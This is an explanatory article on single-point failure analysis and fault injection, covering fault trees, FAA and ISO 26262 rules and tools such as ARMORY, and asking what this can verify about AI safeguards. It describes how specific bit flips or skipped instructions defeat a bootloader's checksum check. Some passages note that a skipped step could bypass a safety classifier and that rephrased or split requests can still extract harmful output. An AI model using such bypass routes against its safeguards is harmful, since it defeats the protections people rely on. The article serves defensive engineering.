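# Single-Point Failure Analysis of AI Safety Mechanisms and What Exhaustive Fault Injection Can Verify

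## Faults, failures and safeguards in programs and in neural networks

Single-point failure analysis is the search for any single part of a system whose breakdown would by itself make the system do something it must not do. One method is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause or simulate a breakdown and observe what follows. For a small program, an engineer can test every breakdown of a chosen kind, one at a time.

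Hoffmann, Schellenberg and Paar (2021), in *ARMORY*, simulated a bootloader with each instruction (elementary step) skipped in turn. A bootloader is the short program that runs when a device starts up and checks whether the rest of the device's software is genuine. After they duplicated the bootloader's instructions to protect it, no single skip made the device run forged software.

Developers of AI models build safeguards too. For example, they train a chatbot to refuse requests for instructions for making a nerve agent, and they would like to show that no single fault would make it comply. This resembles the question about the bootloader, which has an exact meaning only because its terms do. Some of those terms are much harder to define precisely for a neural network.

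### A lock with a four-digit PIN

*SoK*, a beginner's introduction to fault injection (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), includes a PIN-checking program of about thirty lines. The program compares the typed digits with the stored digits one at a time. At the first mismatch, it subtracts one from the number of remaining tries and returns 1, for failure. If all four digits match, it resets the tries to three and returns 0, for success. A small computer in a door lock could run this program, and another piece of the lock's software could then read the returned value and release the bolt if it is 0.

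A *fault* is a change to a system's code, data or hardware state that its designer did not intend. For example, a disturbance might flip the last bit of the value that a lock's program returns, turning a 1 into a 0. A *failure* is the system doing what it must not do, such as the lock releasing its bolt for someone who has no right to enter. If the lock opens on a 0, the flipped bit leads directly to a failure. Many faults cause no failure, because a flip may land in memory that the program never reads again, or the program may overwrite the damaged value before using it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard source for this vocabulary, adds a stage between fault and failure called an *error*, which is the damaged part of the system's state. A fault that has not yet produced an error is *dormant*.

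A failure can also happen without a fault. Suppose a burglar watches the owner type the PIN, then comes back at night and types it. The bolt releases, and every instruction has run as the designer intended. Avižienis and colleagues would say the lock has a specification fault, because they use "fault" for nearly any cause of trouble, including a specification that failed to describe what the users needed. That usage is reasonable, but the narrower sense is more useful for fault injection, because a tool can inject only a change that somebody can write down.

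A *fault model* is the stated set of faults that an analysis considers, such as "any one instruction is skipped" or "any one bit of the returned value flips". A safeguard that works under one fault model can fail under another. Liu and colleagues also print a hardened version of the PIN program, which returns 10101010 for success and 01010101 for failure. These values differ in all eight bits, so no single bit flip can turn one into the other, but a fault that replaces the whole byte could. The new values also don't protect against a fault that skips the jump after a mismatch, which could let the program accept a guess with one wrong digit.

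The last term is the *failure condition*, the test that decides whether a faulted run counts as a failure. For the lock, the condition might be that the program returned "success" although the typed digits differ from the stored ones. Hoffmann and colleagues call this an exploitability model. Under their equally precise model for the bootloader, a run counts as a failure if it reaches the function that starts the new software even though the software's checksum (a short number computed from its contents) does not match the expected one. A computer can check this automatically, thousands of times a minute. But a failure condition is a proxy for the failures people care about, so somebody has to choose it well. The lock's condition, for example, misses the burglar who knows the PIN.

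### Where faults come from

Some faults are physical accidents. Liu and colleagues mention a cosmic ray that made an election system count 4,096 extra votes. One flipped bit in a binary counter can add exactly that number, which is two to the twelfth power. Memory and circuits also wear out, or leave the factory with defects. People can cause faults deliberately by briefly dropping a chip's supply voltage or by sending an electromagnetic pulse into it from a coil held close by. Rowhammer needs no physical access. A program reads the same row of memory repeatedly, as few as 139,000 times, until cells in the neighbouring rows lose their charge. Ordinary software bugs also cause faults, as when a program writes past the end of its own storage and overwrites whatever lies next to it.

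### Instructions and weights

A program called a compiler translates the text a programmer writes into instructions that a processor can run. On the chips that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, each instruction is a number of 16 or 32 bits that makes the processor carry out one small operation, such as copying a value from memory into a register (a storage slot inside the processor), comparing two values, or jumping to another place in the program. In one listing that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the instruction that compares register 3 with the number 1 occupies two bytes, 2b and 01 in hexadecimal. Flipping one particular bit changes the bytes to 23 and 01, which on this type of chip is the instruction that puts the number 1 into register 3, so the comparison no longer happens. Faults in code can be this drastic, but the engineer knows where to look for them, because the lock's decision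 consists of a few comparisons and jumps at known addresses.

A neural network also runs on instructions, but what it has learned lies elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a network as layers of connected units, called neurons, in which each connection has a strength, called a weight. A weight is simply a stored number. Each neuron multiplies every number that comes in by the weight of its connection and adds up the products. In many networks a fixed rule then adjusts the sum, for instance by replacing anything negative with zero. The outcome is the neuron's *activation*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. With two inputs, 1 and 2, and two neurons, the arithmetic looks like this:

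first neuron: 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1

second neuron: 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5

Those two lines are a matrix multiplication, and the matrix is the table of four weights, with 3 and −1 in the first row and 0.5 and 1 in the second. A large language model performs many such multiplications with far longer rows, along with other operations that relate the words of the text to one another. Its last layer produces a score for every possible next fragment of text. A short conventional program uses the scores to pick a fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

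Now suppose that a fault flips the second weight's sign bit, so that −1 becomes 1. The first neuron's activation is then 5 instead of 1, although the processor has executed the same instructions in the same order. The wrong number passes into the next layer, where it may change the final answer or may have too little effect among thousands of other terms to matter. A damaged weight stays in memory and affects every answer until someone reloads the model, whereas the network computes its activations afresh for each new text.

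Such flips are a practical concern even without an attacker. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) deals with models of up to hundreds of billions of weights, which train on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Computers store extra check bits, known as error-correcting codes, to catch damaged data, but some corruption gets past them. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces this corruption to causes including ageing circuits, hidden defects in the silicon and chips run at aggressive voltages. When it happens, training continues with the wrong numbers instead of crashing.

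### How a model comes to refuse

In the first stage of training, an algorithm shows the network a vast number of text passages. It compares the network's scores for the next fragment of text with the actual fragment, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the prediction. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that would have helped, and repeats the process. The resulting network can continue almost any text, but does not reliably decline any request.

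Developers add the habit afterwards. They may collect harmless and harmful requests together with the replies they want, such as a polite refusal to the question about the nerve agent. Or they have people or other models rate the model's replies. The algorithm adjusts the weights as before, but now to make the preferred replies more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts this kind of training, in which models receive specific kinds of feedback, among the main technical safeguards against misuse.

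Refusal training changes a file of numbers, the model's weights. The program that multiplies the matrices may be the same before and after, and it contains no test of the form "if the request concerns nerve agents, decline". *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the general contrast: in conventional systems developers write the decision logic into the source code, while a neural network derives it from data. So there is no refusal instruction for an engineer to skip. The engineer could skip an instruction in the multiplication code, but everything else the model does relies on the same code. The engineer can alter weights instead, but nothing in the file marks which ones affect refusal, and only experiments can show whether the behaviour depends on a few of them or a great many.

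Some of the vocabulary used for the lock also applies to neural networks. "Any one bit of any one weight flips" is a good fault model, and the faults it covers can be counted. The failure condition is harder to define. For the bootloader, it depends only on whether the forbidden function ran. For the chatbot, a person or a program has to read the reply and decide whether it was harmful. The answer is unclear if the reply opens with a refusal and then gives half the recipe, or if it complies but the recipe would not work. Avižienis and colleagues already allowed that failures in ordinary systems can be "subjective and disputable", and with free text they usually are.

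Failures without faults are also much more common in neural networks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. When that works, every weight still holds the value that training gave it. Yu and colleagues count flawed algorithms, model design and poor training data as faults, so such a failure could be traced to a fault in the training itself. But the designer intended a certain behaviour and did not choose the weights one by one, so there is no correct set of weights to compare the actual one with. The only usable baseline for a fault injection campaign is the released file, and the model can already fail with that file intact.

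### Three things that go by the name of safety mechanism

The safeguard discussed so far is inside the main model, where the weights that produce refusals are part of the same network that produces useful answers. A product usually has other protections around that model, and people also call these safety mechanisms.

A developer can train a second, often smaller network only to screen text. Such a *classifier* scores the user's request, the main model's reply, or both for how likely the text is to be harmful. It is also a learned safeguard, so its behavior depends on its weights and the right result is disputable in some cases, but its job is narrower and its output simpler. The safeguard is a hybrid because a line of conventional code has to compare the score with a threshold and withhold the text if the score is too high, using an ordinary comparison and jump much like those in the lock.

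Conventional code can also serve as the entire safeguard. If a model works as an agent that can make payments from a company's account, a few lines of ordinary code can check each payment before it reaches the bank. The code can reject any payment above 100 pounds or to an account that is not on an approved list, whatever the model has written. The bootloader's checksum comparison is a safeguard of this type. An engineer can test such code by the methods that work for locks and bootloaders, and can state its failure condition exactly. However, the code can enforce only rules that somebody knows how to state exactly, such as limits on amounts and account numbers. No one has written a short program that distinguishes a dangerous paragraph of chemistry from a textbook one, which is why developers turned to trained safeguards for that purpose.

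Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* recommend layering several safeguards, an approach called defence-in-depth, because each has its own weaknesses. A harmful reply then has to get past both the model's training and the classifier. How much this helps depends partly on the conventional code that sends each reply to the classifier and waits for the score before letting the text through. If a fault makes the processor skip that step, the classifier never receives the text, however well its developers trained it.

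## How single-point failure analysis works

One skipped step could disable a chatbot's classifier, and an engineer would want to find that step before anyone relies on the product. Engineers usually begin such a search on paper, from drawings and parts lists, using two standard methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each part and work out what happens if it breaks. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the parts that could cause it.

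People who use these methods, for example in aerospace and nuclear power, often say that a broken component has "failed", but in the terms used for the lock, a broken component is only a fault.

### From a broken part to its consequences

In an FMEA, the analyst lists the components and the ways each can break (its *failure modes*), traces each failure mode's effect on the system, and ranks the effects by how bad they are. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, works through an example with two amplifiers in parallel, so that one can carry the signal if the other stops.

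Each amplifier has a probability of 0.001 of failing. Experience with the type suggests that 90% of failures are "open", meaning current stops flowing through the amplifier, and 5% are "short", meaning current takes a path it shouldn't. The other 5% fall under 28 rarer modes, such as a weak signal.

| Failure mode | Probability, per amplifier | Effect of one such failure |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.0009 | None, because the other amplifier carries on |
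| Short | 0.00005 | The system fails |
| 28 other modes | 0.00005 | Unknown, so the analyst assumes that the system fails |

Adding up the critical entries for both amplifiers gives 4 × 0.00005, or 0.0002. An analyst who skipped the table and assumed that any broken amplifier stops the system would get 0.002, ten times too high. The table also shows that the second amplifier protects only against open failures. It makes a system failure from a short more likely, because a short in either amplifier is enough to cause one.

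In their handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues grade failures as negligible, marginal, critical or catastrophic. The grade depends on what else has broken. Losing one of two pumps is marginal if the other still runs, and critical if it doesn't. An ordinary FMEA misses this because it considers one broken component at a time. They also warn that the exercise is futile if the team merely fills in the form, and that one person can't survey a complex system.

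### From an accident back to its causes

Fault tree analysis grew out of American missile and aerospace programmes of the early 1960s. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, the *top event*, and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, until reaching *basic events*, which need no further breakdown, such as a stuck valve.

Each step in the tree has to be small. Suppose device D should pass a signal to device E, but the signal never arrives. The immediate cause is that D produced no output, which could happen because D received no input or because D itself is broken. An analyst who goes straight to "D received no input" leaves the second possibility out of the tree.

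Gates connect the events. The event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. The handbook's example is a pipe with two valves, A and B, one after the other:

no water arrives = source stops OR A blocks the flow OR B blocks the flow

water arrives when it shouldn't = source sends water AND A lets it through AND B lets it through

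The pipe and valves are the same in both lines, but one stuck valve is enough to cut off the water, while an unwanted flow requires all three events. Whether a valve is a single point of failure therefore depends on which failure is being analyzed. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts drew three fault trees for the Minuteman nuclear missile, covering an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

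### Cut sets

A *cut set* is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is a *minimal cut set* if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member.

A slightly larger system from the same handbook shows how to find them. Two pipes run side by side from a fuel supply to a motor. One pipe has valves A1 and A2, the other B1 and B2, and the motor runs if either pipe delivers fuel. Let each of these names stand for "this valve is stuck closed", and let T stand for "the tank is empty", which is an addition to the handbook's version. Then:

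no fuel = T OR ((A1 OR A2) AND (B1 OR B2))

Multiplying out the brackets, as in school algebra, gives five minimal cut sets:

{T}, {A1, B1}, {A1, B2}, {A2, B1}, {A2, B2}

No single stuck valve can starve the motor, because each valve appears only in minimal cut sets of two. An empty tank can, so the tank is a single point of failure. The set {T, A1} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal, because an empty tank starves the motor even if valve A1 works.

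When the basic events are independent and rare, the analyst can multiply the probabilities within each cut set and add the results. If each valve sticks with probability 0.01 and the tank is empty with probability 0.001, the four pairs contribute 0.0001 each, the tank contributes 0.001, and the total is 0.0014. The tank accounts for most of the risk although it is only a tenth as likely to fail as any one valve.

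The list of cut sets is useful even without probabilities, which can be hard to estimate well and can be unwelcome. Early in the Apollo programme, somebody calculated the probability of taking astronauts to the Moon and back safely, and the answer was unacceptably low. According to the handbook's foreword, this discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on FMEA and other methods that don't use probabilities.

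### When two protections share a cause

Multiplying failure probabilities is right only if the failures are independent, and failures of redundant parts often aren't. Suppose a boiler has two relief valves, either of which can release enough steam to prevent an explosion, and each fails to open on one occasion in a hundred. If the valves fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the second valve makes it a hundred times less likely that no valve opens.

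But suppose that both valves came from the same batch, or that the same technician fitted them. A flaw in the metal could then stop both. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention valves that someone had installed backwards, a mistake that nobody noticed because nobody tested the valves afterwards. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and the most common way to estimate its probability is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other copies. If p is the probability that one valve fails, then:

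probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each valve fails with probability p = 0.01 and a tenth of failures share a cause, the probability that both valves fail from a shared cause is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each valve also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009, so the probability that both do is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108. Adding the second valve therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about 9, whereas it would reduce it by a factor of 100 if all failures were independent.

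A third identical valve would barely help. If the shared causes disable all three, the probability that all the valves fail falls from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and adding more copies can't bring it below 0.001. The remaining risk comes almost entirely from the shared causes, so money is better spent on a valve of a different design or a different technician. Layered AI safeguards can also share causes of failure.

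The distortion grows as the parts become more reliable. In the handbook's example, three components each fail with probability 0.001, so the probability that all three fail independently is one in a billion. If only 1% of failures have a common cause, the probability rises to one in a hundred thousand, 10,000 times higher.

The FMEA's failure probability of 0.0002 for the whole system does not include the case in which both amplifiers fail open. If the amplifiers are independent, that case has a probability of less than one in a million. If a tenth of the open failures share a cause, the probability rises to about 0.00009, nearly half of the FMEA's total.

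### No single failure may bring down an airliner

Aviation law uses the idea directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised section 25.1309, its main rule on aircraft systems, in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule covers most systems on airliners and other large aeroplanes. The FAA defines a catastrophic outcome as one that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It calls such an outcome a "failure condition", a term that has a different meaning in fault injection. Under the rule, a catastrophic outcome must be "extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure".

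The earlier wording, which LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, required only that any outcome preventing safe flight and landing be extremely improbable. Before the FAA added the new clause, its guidance already emphasised designs that survive single failures. The FAA matched its new text as closely as it could to the section with the same number in CS-25, Europe's certification standard for large aeroplanes.

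Neither demand can replace the other. In the FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), "extremely improbable" corresponds to about one occurrence or fewer in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer might calculate that a bolt breaks once in a hundred billion hours. That meets the limit, but the design is still unacceptable if the broken bolt would destroy the aircraft. The manufacturer has to assume that any single element fails during a flight, however improbable the failure. This is sensible because nobody can observe a bolt for a hundred billion hours, and the calculation could be wrong. The guidance allows an exception for a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but the manufacturer can't use a probability to argue for it.

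The FAA also treats any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent" as a single failure. This is stricter than the beta-factor model, in which a shared cause only raises the probability that components fail together. Under the FAA rule, the failures of two relief valves from one batch count as a single failure until someone shows they are independent.

The rules treat *latent* failures separately. These are failures that nobody notices when they happen, such as a backup that broke last month and hasn't been needed since. If one latent failure and one further failure would together be catastrophic, the manufacturer must show that adding more protection is impractical and must keep the probability of the latent failure at or below 1 in 1,000. In one example from the guidance, a latent failure occurs four times per million hours in a part that mechanics check every 1,000 hours,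 so the probability that the part has failed by the end of that interval is 0.004. The FAA marks the design as non-compliant, even though the joint probability of the two failures is only one in a billion. Checking the part every 250 hours would reduce the latent probability to 0.001.

### Percentages for cars

Carmakers work under a more lenient standard. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sorts hazards into four levels, A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. It sets targets for the share of random hardware faults that a design must guard against, rather than forbidding every dangerous single hardware fault.

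The calculation uses the failure rate of each safety-related piece of hardware, written λ, in failures per hour. Part of that rate may come from *single-point faults*, which lead directly to the hazard because no protective mechanism covers the component. Another part may come from *residual faults*, which get past a mechanism that does cover the component. The single-point fault metric is the share of the total rate that belongs to neither group:

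single-point fault metric = 1 − Σ(λ single-point + λ residual) / Σλ

The sign Σ means "add up over all the safety-related hardware". The latent fault metric then deals with what is left. It measures how much of the remaining rate is free of faults that neither a mechanism nor the driver would notice, and that could be dangerous together with another fault:

latent fault metric = 1 − Σ(λ latent) / Σ(λ − λ single-point − λ residual)

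| Level | Target for single-point faults | Target for latent faults |
|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% |

Suppose the hardware of an electric steering system has 1,000 failures per billion hours. Of these, 8 are single-point or residual, so the first metric is 99.2%. Of the other 992, 80 are latent, so the second is 91.9%. The system meets both targets for level D, although faults that are enough on their own to cause the hazard would still occur 8 times per billion hours. In an aircraft, a single fault that led to a catastrophe would be unacceptable however rarely it occurred.

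A percentage can also make a design whose parts break often look safer than it is, since 1% of a high failure rate may still be many failures. ISO 26262 therefore adds an absolute target, which at level D is fewer than 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken.

### What the analysis takes for granted

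The analysis requires a list of the system's components. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), an earlier manual from the US nuclear regulator, defines a system as "a deterministic entity comprising an interacting collection of discrete elements". The analyst has to decide where the system ends and how finely to divide it. If a telephone's bell is too quiet, it may be enough to examine the telephone itself, but static on the line could come from a junction box down the street. The analyst can also divide a system too finely. A valve can have more than a hundred parts, and Stamatelatos and colleagues advise against listing them all because there are hardly any data on how often each one breaks.

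Analysts must also name the ways each component can fail. A valve can stick open or closed, but a modern microchip can fail in so many ways that the FAA considers an exhaustive part-by-part FMEA impractical. Manufacturers can instead analyse what each function of the chip might do wrong, and compensate for the lost detail by assuming that every failure mode is dangerous. Even with simpler parts, analysts typically cover only the dominant failure modes. The FAA's example of an obscure one is an intermittent short circuit in a monitored signal, which could prevent the monitor from detecting the fault it is meant to catch.

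Finally, the analyst must know the path from each broken component to the harm. The amplifier table depends on understanding the circuit well enough to know that a short stops the system and an open failure doesn't. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that critical systems require near-complete understanding of how they work, because testing can't establish failure rates as low as one in a billion. They add that failures in complex systems often come from unforeseen interactions between components that are working as specified, and that a broken component sometimes sets off such an interaction. A list of broken parts would not reveal these interactions, which they illustrate with examples that include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

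An engineer can list the weights of a neural network and name their failure modes, such as a flipped bit, but does not know how a change in any one weight could lead to a harmful reply.

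## Simulating every single fault in a program

An engineer can see what a fault does to a conventional program by running the program with the fault in place, without first working out how the fault might lead to harm. A computer can repeat this for every fault in the fault model, with one run per fault. *SoK: The apprentice guide to automated fault injection simulation for security evaluation* (Adhikary, Petrucci and colleagues) describes each fault in such a campaign by the part of the program it affects, when it strikes and the change it makes. For example, the processor might skip the 9,000th instruction it would have run.

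ARMORY, the tool Hoffmann and colleagues used to test their bootloader, simulates every single fault in a program for ARM-M processors, a family of small chips common in embedded devices. It works on machine code because one line of source code can become a dozen instructions, and a fault can hit any of them.

### Four inputs

ARMORY runs the program in an emulator, which is software that imitates a processor by reading each instruction and updating its own copy of the registers and memory. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote a new emulator because existing ones are designed for valid instructions, and faults often produce invalid ones. For example, a flipped bit can turn a 32-bit instruction into two 16-bit instructions. Existing emulators would run the first 16 bits and skip the rest, as if the original instruction were still there. They might also carry out an instruction that the chip under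 test doesn't have, and ARMORY would then report an attack that can't work.

The engineer also chooses the fault models. Hoffmann and colleagues used 24. Eight of them change an instruction: the processor skips it, one of its bytes becomes all ones or all zeros, or one of its bits flips. Each change can last for a single execution, which imitates a disturbance while the processor reads the instruction, or for the whole run, which imitates damage to the stored program. The other sixteen change the contents of a register in similar ways. According to the documentation of Trusted Firmware-M, security software for ARM chips, the instruction skip is one of the most common fault models and probably the easiest to apply. ARMORY can't determine whether an attacker could produce a given fault, so the engineer has to judge which models are realistic.

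ARMORY also takes a failure condition as input, which can be any condition that a program can evaluate, such as whether a particular function has run or whether certain output bytes are related in a certain way. Many earlier tools counted any wrong output as a failure, but a wrong output is often useless to an attacker.

Finally, the engineer lists the program addresses where ARMORY should test this condition. Testing it after every instruction would waste time, because the harm usually appears long after the fault. The engineer can also limit the number of instructions in a run, since a fault in a loop counter can make a program run forever.

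### From one injection point to the next

ARMORY first runs the program without faults and records every instruction the processor executes and every register it uses. This recording gives the complete list of *injection points*, the places and moments at which a fault model applies. An instruction that runs 32 times in a loop appears 32 times, because skipping it on the fifth pass may have a different effect from skipping it on the sixth.

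ARMORY then returns to the beginning and runs the program up to the first injection point. It saves the emulated machine's state, applies the fault and lets the program continue. If the program reaches one of the listed addresses, ARMORY tests the failure condition. If the condition is true, ARMORY adds the fault to its list of exploitable faults, with the exact instruction, time and bit. It counts the fault as not exploitable if the program ends without reaching a listed address, runs past the limit or reaches an invalid instruction. (A real chip might crash or reset at an invalid instruction, or behave in a way its documentation doesn't specify.) ARMORY then restores the saved state, which removes the fault and its effects, and moves on to the next injection point.

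Restoring the state is quicker than restarting the program for every fault. ARMORY copies only the parts of memory that have changed, which made it about ten times faster than copying the whole memory each time. The runs are independent, so a machine with many processor cores can work on many faults at once.

Every exploitable fault ARMORY lists should also work on a real chip if an attacker can cause exactly that fault, because the emulator follows the chip's published description and stops wherever that description doesn't define what happens.

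### How a fault gets past the comparison

The bootloader in this campaign reads 128 bytes of firmware, the software the device is about to run. It computes a 32-byte checksum with the standard function SHA-256 and compares the result with the expected checksum one byte at a time. Hoffmann and colleagues gave it only forged firmware, so the bootloader always rejects the firmware in a run without faults.

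A compiler might translate the comparison into something like these ten instructions, in which *i* starts at 0:

1. Load byte *i* of the computed checksum.
2. Load byte *i* of the expected checksum.
3. Compare the two bytes.
4. If they differ, jump to instruction 9.
5. Add 1 to *i*.
6. Compare *i* with 32.
7. If *i* is less than 32, jump to instruction 1.
8. Start the firmware.
9. Report an error.
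10. Return.

Two unrelated checksums have the same first byte only once in 256 times, so with forged firmware the program nearly always jumps from instruction 4 to instruction 9 on the first pass.

Suppose a fault makes the processor skip instruction 4 on that pass, which defeats only one of the 32 comparisons. The program goes on to the second byte despite the mismatch. But that byte almost certainly differs too, and this time instruction 4 works, so the bootloader still rejects the firmware. If the fault is permanent, the processor skips instruction 4 on every pass, and the forged firmware starts.

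Skipping instruction 10 could be worse than skipping instruction 4. The processor would report the error and then, instead of returning, run whatever comes next in memory. If the compiler happened to put the call that starts the firmware there, this one skip would be enough to start it despite the error.

A flipped bit can have a larger effect than a skipped instruction. On these chips, a short conditional jump has 16 bits: four for the kind of instruction, four for the condition and eight for the distance. Flipping one of the condition bits in instruction 4 changes "jump if they differ" to "jump if they are equal". If the flip lasts for only one pass through the loop, it has the same effect as a skip, and the loop detects the forgery at the next byte. If the flip is permanent, the loop rejects the firmware only when it finds a byte that matches. The probability that none of the 32 bytes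 match is (255/256)³², or about 88%, so the damaged bootloader would accept most forgeries and reject the genuine firmware.

Flipping one of the distance bits changes where the jump lands. If each of the ten instructions takes up 16 bits, flipping the last distance bit in instruction 4 makes the jump one instruction shorter. The program still detects the mismatch correctly, but this single flip on one pass makes it jump to instruction 8 instead of instruction 9 and start the forged firmware.

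Hoffmann and colleagues found that most of the exploitable faults in the bootloader changed the target of a jump or turned another instruction into a jump. A register permanently stuck at one value could also defeat the check by making every comparison come out equal.

### Counting the injection points

In one version of the bootloader, the run without faults took 10,489 instructions, nearly all of them for computing the checksum. The number of injection points follows from the fault model:

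skip one instruction: 10,489 × 1 = 10,489

flip one bit, if every instruction has 16 bits: 10,489 × 16 = 167,824

flip one bit, if every instruction has 32 bits: 10,489 × 32 = 335,648

The program contains instructions of both lengths, so the true number of bit flips lies between the last two figures.

After each fault, the program usually has to run to the end, and on average about half of the run is left. Testing every skip therefore takes roughly 10,489 × 10,489 / 2, or 55 million, emulated instructions. Testing every bit flip takes at least 16 times as many, although some runs end early because the fault produces an invalid instruction. Doubling the length of the run doubles the number of injection points and roughly doubles the length of each faulted run, so the total work quadruples.

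### Few exploitable faults in one program, thousands in another

Hoffmann and colleagues tested two programs, the bootloader and an implementation of AES, a widely used encryption method. They compiled each with four settings, which make the compiler aim for faster or smaller code, and applied all 24 fault models to each version. ARMORY took between 0.5 and 22 seconds per version on a computer with 56 cores. (Testing pairs of faults in the bootloader took hours.)

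The table shows the results for two of the fault models, in which a change to an instruction lasts for a single execution.

| Program and compiler setting | Instructions executed | Exploitable skips | Exploitable bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader, O1 | 10,489 | 0 | 15 |
| Bootloader, O2 | 10,742 | 1 | 4 |
| Bootloader, O3 | 6,892 | 1 | 6 |
| Bootloader, Os | 10,825 | 0 | 1 |
| AES, O1 | 1,320 | 568 | 8,082 |
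| AES, O2 | 1,311 | 566 | 7,002 |
| AES, O3 | 874 | 503 | 6,311 |
| AES, Os | 1,382 | 590 | 7,908 |

With compiler setting O2, the processor executed 10,742 instructions, and only one of them let the forged firmware start when skipped. An engineer looking for the weakness by reading the code would have had to find that one instruction. With O1, no single skip worked, but 15 bit flips did, fewer than one in 11,000 of those ARMORY tried. No setting was consistently the safest, so an engineer can't make a program resistant to faults just by choosing the right compiler option.

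Across all 24 models, each version of the bootloader had between 8 and about 25 exploitable faults, whereas each version of the AES program had between 36,000 and 44,000. The failure condition can explain this difference, but the length of the program can't, because the AES runs covered only the last part of the encryption and so were much shorter.

An attacker can break AES by encrypting a text normally, encrypting it again with a fault, and comparing the two results. AES scrambles a block of 16 bytes in several rounds. If the fault damages exactly one byte late in these rounds, the attacker can use the difference between the results to rule out most of the possible keys. Two such comparisons are typically enough to determine each byte of the key. The attacker doesn't need to choose the damaged byte's new value, so Hoffmann and colleagues counted a fault as exploitable if the program finished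 and exactly one byte had been wrong at some point in the relevant rounds. ARMORY checked this by working backwards from the encrypted result.

Many small disturbances meet that condition, including 43% of all single skips at setting O1. The bootloader counts as failing only if a fault makes the program reach one particular function that it would otherwise avoid, and most damage to the checksum calculation only replaces one wrong checksum with another. If the failure condition had been "the program computes a different checksum", many of the 10,489 skips would probably have counted as failures.

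Permanent register faults were hardly ever exploitable in AES, because a register that stays wrong tends to damage many bytes and the attack needs exactly one damaged byte. In the bootloader, these faults were about as useful to an attacker as the other kinds, so AES isn't simply more fragile than the bootloader.

### Failing every memory allocation in turn

Programmers also use this method to test for ordinary breakdowns rather than attacks. SQLite, a database engine, has about 156,000 lines of code and 590 times as much test code. It often runs on small devices that can run out of memory. When that happens, a program's requests for more memory fail, and a badly written program might crash or leave a database half changed.

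SQLite lets other software replace the function that allocates memory, so its developers can substitute one that fails on command. They make the first memory request fail, carry out a database operation and check that SQLite handled the failure correctly. They then repeat the operation with the second request failing, then the third, and so on. The loop ends when the operation finishes without reaching the planned failure. If an operation makes 40 requests, the first 40 runs each contain a failure and the 41st contains none.

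That last run serves the same purpose as ARMORY's recording. The developers don't need to count the requests beforehand, because the loop continues until it reaches the end of the list. They run the whole loop twice, once with only the chosen request failing and once with all later requests failing too, as they might on a device that has run out of memory.

SQLite uses the same loop to test for file read and write errors, which can come from a full disk or a broken network connection. Afterwards, a built-in command checks the database for corruption. In another test, the loop simulates a power cut after each file operation in turn. To pass, the database must be well formed when it reopens, and the interrupted change must be either complete or entirely undone.

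The power cut test covers every moment in the operation but only a sample of the possible damage. There are a huge number of ways a real power cut can damage the data the device was writing, so the test software applies random damage and repeats the check several times for each moment.

### Injecting, patching and injecting again

A campaign that finds exploitable faults also shows where they are, so an engineer can repair those places and run the campaign again. *Rewrite to Reinforce* (Kiaei, Breunesse and colleagues, 2020) automates this for programs whose source code is no longer available. The method needs a "good" input, such as the right PIN, and a "bad" one. A tool called the faulter runs the program with the bad input and injects a fault at each instruction in turn. If the program then behaves as if the input were good, the faulter records the fault.

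A second tool, the patcher, replaces each vulnerable instruction with a more fault-resistant sequence. After an instruction that copies a value from memory into a register, the patcher adds one that compares the two. If they don't match, the program calls a fault handler. The comparison can catch a skipped copy, and if the processor skips the comparison instead, the copy has already worked.

The faulter must then retest the whole program, because a patch adds instructions and changes the distances between existing ones, which can create new vulnerabilities. The process stops when the faulter finds no more vulnerabilities or the patcher can't repair those that remain.

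Kiaei and colleagues tried this on a PIN checker and a bootloader. They removed every vulnerability to instruction skips but only half of the points vulnerable to single bit flips, so the loop can end with known exploitable faults unfixed. The patches made the two programs 18% and 20% larger. They estimate that duplicating and checking every instruction would add at least 300%.

Ledger's *Integrating fault injection in development workflows* describes a version of this loop for everyday programming. Ledger makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, and its tool, fi_check, runs alongside a programmer's other automated tests. The programmer writes a test that calls a function with a wrong PIN and should always get "false". The tool repeats the call with a fault at each instruction in turn and reports any fault that produces "true" without a crash.

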